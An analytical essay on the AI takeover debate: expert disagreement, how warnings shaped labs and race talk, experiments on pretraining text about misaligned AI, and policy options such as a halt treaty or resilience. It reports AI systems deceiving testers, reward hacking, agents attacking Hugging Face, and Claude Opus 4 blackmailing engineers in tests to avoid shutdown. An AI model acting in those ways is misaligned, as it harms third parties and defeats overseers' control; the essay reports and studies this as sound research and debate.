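The first two comparisons would be easy to make, but nobody seems to have made them for AI safety. None of the five is decisive alone. For example, people's estimates can converge because they exchanged good evidence, so an interviewer would also have to ask what changed their minds.

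Before about 2020, most arguments that AI could take over went back to a handful of writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since then, researchers have caught AI models deceiving their testers and exploiting flaws in their own training, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers. Somebody who had never heard of those writers could worry about AI on this evidence. Transformer has reported a warning that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the papers on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, and may have read too much into what they saw. However, outside teams can repeat those experiments, which is not possible with a thought experiment such as the one about an AI that makes paper clips.

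Researchers outside the AI safety community disagree about the danger. The survey median of 5% comes mostly from AI researchers with no tie to that community. The fear is therefore not a delusion peculiar to the community, but 5% is far too low to support near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton built his career outside the community and began to warn about AI in 2023, largely because he had concluded that digital systems might learn better than brains do, since many copies can share what each one learns. His opinion is therefore stronger evidence than that of another person who came to the subject through LessWrong. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on the same technology, has seen much the same evidence and thinks the danger is negligible.

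## How opposed accounts of AI strengthen each other and affect what is built

LeCun dismisses the danger partly because he doubts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Many AI enthusiasts don't share this doubt. Like Yudkowsky, they expect superintelligence to remake the world, and they disagree with him mainly about whether the result will be good for people. Yudkowsky and the enthusiasts therefore spread some of the same beliefs, even among people who reject their conclusions.

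### Premises that opponents share

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims but predicts harm instead of benefit. For example, a critic who warns that social media companies can control people's minds repeats what those companies want advertisers to believe.

Adam Becker makes a similar charge about AI in an Atlantic article quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He thinks people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as people who believe it will solve every problem. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are blunter in their book *The AI Con*: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Religion News Service also cites a Super Bowl commercial in which an actor imagines Amazon's Alexa+ killing him in several ways. Amazon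 evidently didn't expect the joke to put customers off, but the commercial is poor evidence about the effect of sincere warnings.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts expert opinion into three schools and shows more exactly what the two sides share.

| | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When superintelligence arrives | possibly within a few years | possibly within a few years | progress is slower |
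| What AI can do | overpower every rival state | overpower humanity | do many human jobs faster and more cheaply |
| Who controls it | whoever builds it first | nobody | people, through existing institutions |

The dominance and extinction schools agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. A government official could therefore accept nearly everything Yudkowsky says, disagree with him only about control, and conclude that her country must build superintelligence first.

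The four researchers work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, so they have a reason to present extinction as one of the main schools. Their classification also hides some of the paths discussed earlier. They treat gradual disempowerment as another route to the outcome the extinction school predicts, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk has no obvious place because it involves catastrophe without superintelligence.

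A warning about AI can make it more attractive to investors. Suppose an investor thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in time to make her rich, and has never thought about the dangers. After reading a book on AI takeover, she raises that chance to 40% and believes that superintelligence, if it arrives, carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe has risen from zero to 12%, but her estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives without catastrophe has also risen, from 10% to 28%. If she cares only about her returns, she now has more reason to invest.

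With these numbers, the book would put her off only if it convinced her that the chance of superintelligence ending in catastrophe was above 75%. Accepting Yudkowsky's near certainty would therefore put her off AI, while accepting the 10–25% that Amadori and colleagues report for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would leave it attractive to her.

None of this makes the shared premises false. An oil company and a climate campaigner may agree that a field contains a billion barrels, and a geologist can check whether they are right. Criti-hype is a fault only if the critic has repeated an exaggeration. But the agreement isn't much evidence for the premises, because both sides learned many of them from the same few writers, including Good and Bostrom. O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that people have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades"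 since the middle of the twentieth century. That record is a good reason to be careful about dates, but it is weaker evidence about what AI could do once it arrives.

### How the positions in between drop out

Rival camps also define themselves against each other. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev) compares a manifesto-like text from each of three camps. MIRI represents people concerned about existential risk, the investor Marc Andreessen represents those who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms. Andreessen treats caution as an enemy of progress and links his critics with Luddites and communists. DAIR rejects both MIRI's fear and Andreessen's triumphalism.

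Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each of the three texts describes a future that is largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to organise and refuse harmful technology. The texts leave little room for a government that wants to try a modest policy and see how it works.

They call this determinism, a rather broad use of the word. A doctor who says a patient will die without an operation is making the same kind of claim, and she may be right. They also studied only one text per group, and people make manifestos stark on purpose. They argue that similar assumptions have entered policy, citing President Biden's 2023 order, which based reporting requirements for AI models on the amount of computing used to train them. But they acknowledge that they don't know how such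 ideas reach policymakers. Regulators may have chosen computing simply because they could measure it.

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, the debate seemed to narrow further. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people treated the risk of extinction either as real and imminent or as a "psyop", a deliberate deception by AI companies and their former staff. Hardly anyone considered that the warnings could be sincere but wrong. As they put it, everyone seemed to assume that the people raising the alarm were geniuses and argued only about whether they were good or evil.

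Writing in Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz noticed much the same thing. The two opinions he saw getting attention were that AI has a good chance of killing everyone and that such warnings are marketing. His own view fits neither. He thinks that nobody can quantify the risk, that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear it anyway, and that self-improving AI is a research goal companies may or may not reach. Newport argues for another overlooked position in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

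These writers all hold middle positions, so they may be quick to feel that the middle is ignored. None of them counted articles or surveyed readers, and each has an audience. But Narayanan and Kapoor offer a convincing explanation of how one camp fed the other. After Coxon's post, people in AI safety backed him so loudly and unanimously that outsiders concluded somebody must have organised it. Their opponents took this support, which people in AI safety saw as honest agreement, as proof of a plot. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anybody organised it.

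### When distrust spreads between subjects

Distrust of this kind can affect what people believe about subjects unrelated to the original quarrel. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses a computer model to explain why people who disagree about one question often disagree about others. It builds on Zollman's model, in which scientists who trust one another's results end up agreeing, though sometimes on the worse method.

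Weatherall and O'Connor made two changes to the model. Its scientists form beliefs about more than one question, and they give less weight to evidence from colleagues whose beliefs across all the questions differ from their own. Discounting that evidence makes some sense, because anyone who trusts her own judgement has reason to think that a person who keeps reaching different conclusions is less reliable.

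For example, suppose Ana and Cleo both think there is a 90% chance that AI takeover is a serious danger, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. None of them has a view on whether AI tutors help children learn to read, so they all start at 50%. Cleo runs a trial and finds that the tutors help. Ana believes her and moves to 80%, but Ben suspects that Cleo is gullible about AI and stays at 50%. Ana and Ben now differ on two questions instead of one, and the straight-line distance between their views has grown from 0.70 to 0.76. Ben will therefore take Ana's evidence about takeover even less seriously than before.

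In the model, this process produces factions whose members agree with one another on several unrelated questions and disagree with the other faction on all of them. Factions can form when a new question comes up among scientists who are already divided, or when scientists form all their beliefs at the same time. This can happen even if the scientists have no ideology, financial interest or psychological bias. Their beliefs generally become less accurate as a result.

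In the model, a scientist who has given up on the better method produces no evidence about it, so only results from people she distrusts can change her mind. This seems especially relevant to AI, because someone who thinks takeover is a fantasy is unlikely to spend years testing whether AI models scheme. Most of the evidence will come from people who were already worried, and he will discount it for that reason.

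Weatherall and O'Connor say that their model shows how factions could form, not that real ones formed this way. The model is also harder to apply to AI because many of the questions are connected. Someone who thinks AI will stay weak has good reason to doubt both that it will cure cancer and that it will kill everyone. The concerned and sceptical forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together nearly agreed about how capable AI would become, which is some evidence against strong factions. Researchers could test the model by showing people the same trial of AI tutors, telling half that a safety campaigner ran it and half that a well-known sceptic did.

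### Fear and the founding of laboratories

People who warned about AI also influenced those who built it. In a very hostile 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up AI than those who say it could kill everyone.

Much of this influence came through personal contacts. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis went to Thiel's house to ask for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, came to fear AI through Yudkowsky's blog posts. He invested in DeepMind in 2011 and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote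 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was partly teasing, but Torres thinks he was right.

Fear of what other people would build seems to have mattered as well. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and about four months later he announced his own AI company.

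This is good evidence that warnings influenced particular founders and investors. Torres goes further and suggests that there would probably be no race to build AGI without the people who gave these warnings, which is much harder to believe. Neural networks began to improve rapidly around 2012 because of better chips, more data and the work of researchers who mostly had no connection with Yudkowsky. Google already had a large team working on them. Somebody would very likely have built large language models anyway, though perhaps a few years later and with different people in charge.

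Some of Yudkowsky's influence also came from enthusiasm for the Singularity rather than from warnings about AI. According to Salon, the mailing list he started in 2001, to which Legg contributed, described itself as covering "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Some young researchers may have joined to hear about those strategies.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their own account in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think most founders never really believed in the danger. They write that in 2015 an ambitious executive could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by saying that AI might end the world, because some funders believed it more sincerely than he did. Some people at the time did think alignment would be truly hard, they add, but none of them founded OpenAI.

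Nobody can check what the founders privately felt, and Yudkowsky and Soares have an obvious reason to distance their arguments from the companies. But even if they are right about the founders, the warnings still helped the companies by creating funders who rewarded people for sounding worried.

### Talk of a race

Once several laboratories existed, each could point to the others as a reason to hurry. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge distinguished three dangers. Somebody might win a race for AI and dominate everyone else. The racers might neglect safety. And talking about a race might be dangerous even if no race had begun, because frightened governments think less carefully, cooperate less and may start racing in response.

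A simple game shows how talk could have this effect. Two governments each decide whether to develop AI slowly or to race. The table shows how much one of them values each result, with higher numbers being better.

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 3 |

The best result for both governments is that they both go slowly. But being left behind is so bad that a government should go slowly only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 60%. At 70%, going slowly is worth 7 on average and racing is worth 6.5. If a few alarming speeches then lower its estimate to 50%, going slowly is worth 5 and racing is worth 5.5. Although neither government's goals have changed, the first starts to race, its rival notices and does the same, and what the speeches warned of happens.

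If the prize for racing alone is large enough, as it would be if the 8 in the table were 12, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and talk makes no difference. The dominance school sees superintelligence roughly this way, but someone who believes that racing would kill everyone sees nothing to gain from it. So how a takeover scenario affects a government may depend on how much of it the government accepts. If officials accept only that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, the scenario gives them a reason to race.

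Something like this has happened before. Around 1960, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union. The United States was in fact well ahead, but it then built many more missiles.

For AI the evidence is thinner. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such language makes it hard for a country to change course, because it leads to investments that then have to pay off. O'Sullivan describes a similar process among companies, in which investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers move to where the funding is, other approaches to AI "starve", and the future comes to resemble the prediction.

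Neither account measures how much the language contributed. Companies also had plenty of ordinary reasons to invest after ChatGPT attracted a huge number of users in 2022. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already racing may look for a respectable reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers now often explain their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, but that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. If that is true, fear of China can't have started OpenAI, though it could still make OpenAI harder to slow down. Musk gave a reason that doesn't require a rival country. He said in 2025 that AI was coming whatever he did, so he could be "a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to participate.

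### Training AI on text about misaligned AI

Goertzel feared that the takeover scenario would fulfil itself by driving careful people out of the field. It might also do so more directly, because the text that a language model learns from in pretraining includes decades of stories and essays about machines that turn on people. A model asked to play an AI assistant might draw on them to predict how an AI behaves, even after post-training, the later stage that trains it to be helpful and harmless.

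Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which makes them far smaller than the leading systems. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The main difference was in the text about AI:

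- One model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI.
- For another, a filter removed nearly all the text about AI, along with text about evil machines in fiction. This affected about 9% of the documents.
- A third had the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems facing a dilemma chose the misaligned action. These made up about 1% of the total.
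- The fourth had the same amount of extra text, but the AI systems in it chose the aligned action.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In a question based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, which came from textbooks, tested whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

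| Text about AI | Misaligned answers where the extra documents covered the situation | Misaligned answers where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the first two rows is the best evidence so far that what people write about AI can make a model behave worse. We can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from takeover scenarios, because the filter also removed news, technical writing and science fiction. A model trained on almost no text about AI may also fail to recognize what an AI would gain from the misaligned action.

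The extra text about misaligned AI had surprisingly little effect. It raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points, to 51%, in situations the documents covered, and didn't raise it in others. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51% doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. After post-training, the model trained on the extra text gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the harm lasted in some versions where they added the text about misaligned AI only late in training.

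The text about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on this text gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It also scored two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability. Many of the documents about aligned AI describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. The most effective treatment in the experiment therefore included writing about the danger, and it worked better than removing the subject altogether.

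Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They also tested the models with multiple-choice questions, which show what a model tends to pick but not what it would do with real tools over a long task.

Anthropic has found something similar in larger models. In a fictional test, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of trials to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the behaviour mostly came from pretraining and that post-training had failed to remove it. One clue was that in a related test a Claude model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were playing a stock character. Another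 was that the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% when they trained a model on artificial text, made up of documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely learned" what to expect of an AI from science fiction. Anthropic made a stronger claim in an X post that appears in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments don't establish this, because nobody removed such text from Claude's pretraining data and checked whether the blackmail stopped, as Tice and colleagues did with their much smaller models. Good stories about AI might reduce blackmail whatever caused it, just as aspirin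 relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas also sharply reduced its misbehaviour, even though they weren't stories about AI.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since blaming internet text makes the company look better than blaming its own training. It does accept part of the blame. *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the research, says that post-training was not discouraging the behaviour enough, and that nobody yet knows whether the new methods will keep working as models become more capable.

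Even if later experiments confirm that stories about takeover make AI more dangerous, the stories could still be right. Similarly, a rumour of failure can cause a run on a bank that was already insolvent. If text that nobody chose for the purpose can give a model bad aims, that is a reason to worry more about misalignment. But the same experiments also give Yudkowsky's critics some support. About 1% of the training text changed the models' choices a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training barely shapes what an AI will do. Yudkowsky could answer that a model can pick the right option in a quiz for many reasons, and that a few of those reasons would disappear once it was strong enough to get its way.

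Developers can address the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy by filtering a model's training data or adding better examples to it, so nobody has to stop writing about AI takeover. Adding examples worked even when Tice and colleagues did it near the end of pretraining.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many of Coxon's critics would say that all this takes the companies too seriously. Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign public statements about extinction are sincere, but they think others are running a con, using the supposed danger to advertise the power of the product. Futurism's *Blame Game* interprets Anthropic's research on blackmail similarly, as the industry describing a frightening problem to sell the solution.

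The investor in the earlier calculation shows that this could work. But Kantrowitz gives a strong reason to doubt that it explains the 2026 warnings. AI companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could slow data centre construction and hurt those plans. He writes that the warnings are "a massive failure" as marketing. He sees a clearer benefit for the people who speak out, since they can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he adds that this doesn't make them wrong.

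The companies also did things in 2026 that an advertiser would probably avoid. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Publicity might justify a two-week pause, but it is a weaker explanation for giving up a major product launch, which is expensive.

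Actual failures explain some of these pauses better than warnings about extinction do. OpenAI's August pause came after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned, and the company shelved the new model because of test results. People who feared extinction had spent years urging companies to run such tests, so they may deserve some indirect credit, but nobody has shown how much.

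The calls for a slower pace are a better candidate. On 12 September, within days of Coxon's post, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with him. The timing suggests that the public alarm had some influence, but Amodei had been talking about catastrophic risk for years. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself alone only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries, require others to act too, and a company near the front loses much less if everybody slows down than if it slows down alone.

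The pauses don't rebut O'Sullivan's version of the complaint. He thinks the warnings bring AI companies authority more than sales, by making their heads look like reluctant guardians whom governments must consult and had better not hinder. A company trusted to pause itself might escape stricter rules, so a pause could even help it. This is possible but hard to test, because a sincere company and a calculating one would both pause. O'Sullivan treats nearly everything the companies do about safety as theatre, which leaves them no way to show that they are sincere.

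Private statements are better evidence of what people believe. Altman's 2015 email to Musk expressed much the same worry about who would build AI as his public statements did, before OpenAI existed or had anything to sell. But Musk was a possible funder and already known to be afraid of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that an ambitious founder would want to sound worried to a reader like him.

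## Choosing policy while several paths remain possible

Governments have to decide what to do about AI, and they can do so without knowing whether the companies' warnings are sincere. A policy that protects people against an AI takeover may leave them more exposed to harm if AI develops differently, so the right choice depends partly on how much confidence the takeover scenario deserves.

### A halt, stronger defences or better monitoring

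Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and four of their colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty for one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing goes into training a new model. They measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes:

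- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they would need no approval.

The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could still use existing models, but anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

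The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think the limits would fail without it, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, a developer would need only about 1/59,000 of the computing, and inspectors could no longer find dangerous projects by watching data centres. The halt could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems.

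In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that too many people already know how to build such AI, and that if thousands of applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all.

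Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives more concrete proposals. Governments could pay people who report software flaws, screen orders for synthetic biology, and help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to test their own security. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defence.

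That is a good precedent for cybersecurity, though they concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the internet's early years, before defenders caught up. A similar delay could be much worse with a pathogen. Scher and colleagues think some weapons, possibly including biological ones, will be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can restrict those without restricting AI. This answer is reasonable for human attackers but less reassuring for a superintelligence that could invent a method nobody is guarding against.

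Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread from one bank to another. She thinks separate systems for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which harms can build up unnoticed. Her network would work alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI, modelled partly on the control of nuclear weapons. But until someone sets thresholds for action, the network could accurately record a society's decline without triggering any response.

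### Where the policies conflict

Mowshowitz noticed that guarding against AI takeover and against concentrated power can call for opposite measures. Narayanan and Kapoor think this tension is inescapable and doubt that a compromise would work. The table compares some of the proposed measures.

| Measure | Takeover | Misuse by people | Slow loss of influence or resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, audits and protection for whistleblowers | helps | helps | helps |
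| Screening of orders for synthetic biology | blocks one method of attack | helps | little effect |
| International limits on training | help if countries comply | help while they hold | disputed |
| Open release of powerful models | makes control harder | equips attackers and defenders | spreads control over AI |

The first row is the easiest place to start. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides already support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the American federal government had not yet taken concrete action on them. They also see some value in testing models before release, since even a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare. People who disagree about superintelligence could therefore still support a limited mix of delay and defence.

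The third row is disputed because each side thinks the other's policy would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. But they think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency powers over AI would become permanent and spread to later technologies. But one of their own examples, US restrictions on encryption software, suggests that such powers can be reversed. The government imposed the restrictions because criminals might use the software, and court rulings and executive action eventually removed them.

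Both policies would also be hard to carry out. The halt needs rival powers to cooperate on a scale that Scher and colleagues admit has no political support yet. Resilience needs legislation, money and many agencies working together, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the American government is good at this.

### An example with two worlds

Suppose a government thinks that one of two things will happen if it does nothing. In the takeover world, misaligned superintelligence seizes power. In the gradual world, AI slowly weakens institutions and people's influence over them. The government can support a halt, spend everything on resilience, or do some of both. These invented figures give the loss from each choice.

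| Policy | Takeover world | Gradual world |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10 | 60 |
| Resilience | 100 | 20 |
| Mixture | 50 | 30 |

If p is the probability of the takeover world, the expected loss is 60 − 50p for the halt, 20 + 80p for resilience and 30 + 20p for the mixture.

| Probability of the takeover world | Halt | Resilience | Mixture | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 28 | 32 | resilience |
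| 30% | 45 | 44 | 36 | mixture |
| 60% | 30 | 68 | 42 | halt |
| 95% | 12.5 | 96 | 49 | halt |

The mixture is best when p is between about 17% and 43%. Below that range resilience is best, and above it the halt is. At Yudkowsky's 99.5%, the mixture's expected loss would be almost five times the halt's, and money spent on the gradual world would look like waste. Someone that confident has no reason to spread their effort, so that confidence needs a good justification. It doesn't need to be precise, since the halt is still best if p falls from 95% to 60%, although at 40% the mixture is slightly better.

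The case for a halt doesn't require near certainty. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, and in the example they are right if extinction is bad enough. If all the losses in the takeover world are ten times as large, the halt is best whenever p is above about 7%. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects to this kind of calculation because almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. That is a reason to examine the probability carefully, but it doesn't make extinction a smaller loss. A better objection is that the losses in the gradual world might be permanent too. If they should also be ten times as large, the mixture is again best when p is between 17% and 43%.

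People who agreed on p could still disagree about the other numbers. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states, so they might put its loss in the gradual world at 25, which would give the halt a lower expected loss than the mixture at every probability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could enforce a halt. If it had an even chance of collapsing, and a collapse led to the full loss of 100, its expected loss in the takeover world would rise from 10 to 55. The mixture would then be the better choice even if the probability of that world were 100%, and at every lower probability too.

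The example also leaves out what a government could learn. At a p of 30%, the best policy without further evidence is the mixture, which has an expected loss of 36. A government that could find out which world it was in before choosing would use the halt in one and resilience in the other, for an expected loss of 17. Good evidence could therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 19, or more than half. This is a strong argument for research into all the paths, provided the government can still act on what it learns.

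Each side says the other's policy would close off choices. Scher and colleagues argue that the longer governments wait, the more chips spread to places inspectors can't find. They say that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control its use, which requires more intrusive inspections. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to begin with resilience and be ready to change course. They add that access to open models helps outside researchers study the risks, so restrictions could leave everyone knowing less. However, the two mistakes aren't equally easy to correct, because governments can end a halt, though perhaps with difficulty, while extinction is permanent.

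A halt would also cause irreversible harm. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom means that people are already dying of age and disease, which superintelligence might prevent. Whether that benefit outweighs the danger depends on how long a delay lasts, how much safer it makes the result, and how much weight future generations get compared with people alive now.

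### Planning with several scenarios

Some public bodies write several scenarios and test policies against all of them, so they don't have to choose one probability. They usually begin with questions whose answers could greatly change the outcome, such as how fast AI will improve or who will control it. They combine possible answers into a few consistent futures and write a narrative for each. An official can then ask, for example, whether a plan to retrain workers would make sense if AI stalled or if it replaced most office jobs within five years.

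The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published five such futures in June 2026 in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which updates an earlier set and draws on experts from government, universities and industry. The five scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. GO-Science wants departments to use them as a shared baseline. It stresses that they are not predictions, since the real future may combine parts of several. For the earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, it also commissioned research into what members of the public thought of the scenarios.

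Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD. They used expert opinion and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. The centre chose them partly for their variety, so that officials could look for policies that would work in all five.

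Scenarios that differ only in the speed of AI progress may not cover every path. They could omit gradual disempowerment, for example, because people could lose influence to AI whether progress is fairly slow or very fast. If a report describes five futures without saying how likely each one is, a reader may also wrongly assume that each has a 20% chance.

Publishing a set of scenarios doesn't show that it improves decisions. The experiments on fault trees and on explaining a second outcome give some indirect evidence that it does, but they did not test whether officials who read several scenarios choose better policies. Researchers could test that by giving similar teams of officials the same budget and either one scenario or five, and then judging how well each team's plan would work in a scenario that no team had seen.

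### Examining the path instead of the number

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation with p. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that past events can't be used to estimate the odds of human extinction by AI, because none is similar enough. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong. In the example, a government that refused to estimate p could instead pick the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. That would be the mixture, where the loss is never more than 50. The government would still have to estimate the losses, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider very uncertain.

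Two critics of environmental alarm made a related argument in Breakthrough Journal in autumn 2026. They say people should examine the pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions behind claims about it, before trusting a precise figure. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and remedies are more readily available than either alarmists or their critics think.

Their best example is the attack on Hugging Face. In their account, training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget inside a poorly secured testing environment, with its standard commercial safeguards switched off. A developer can work out a remedy for each of these steps and adopt it now, but can't derive one from a P(doom) of 5% or 50%.

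They also object to extinction as the standard for judging AI safety. They describe a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though hundreds of millions of people or more could die. A government should try to prevent such a war whether or not anyone would survive it. That is a good argument for studying a wider range of disasters, and accepting it doesn't require dismissing AI takeover.

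The *Breakthrough Journal* writers largely dismiss misalignment, and their case is weaker here. They call the concept incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a weapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. But only the second model has an aim its makers didn't intend. The writers also rely on incidents that people noticed and could explain afterwards. Yudkowsky fears a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, and a study of past failures could easily miss that danger.

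In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) describes an attempt to combine causal pathways with forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, is part of the project, in which AI systems forecast losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, though they are an odd choice to judge this question. The forecasts of smaller losses are more useful, because people can check them and may learn something about the larger dangers. But a good record of forecasting thefts and accidents would still be weak evidence about takeover if takeover has a different cause.

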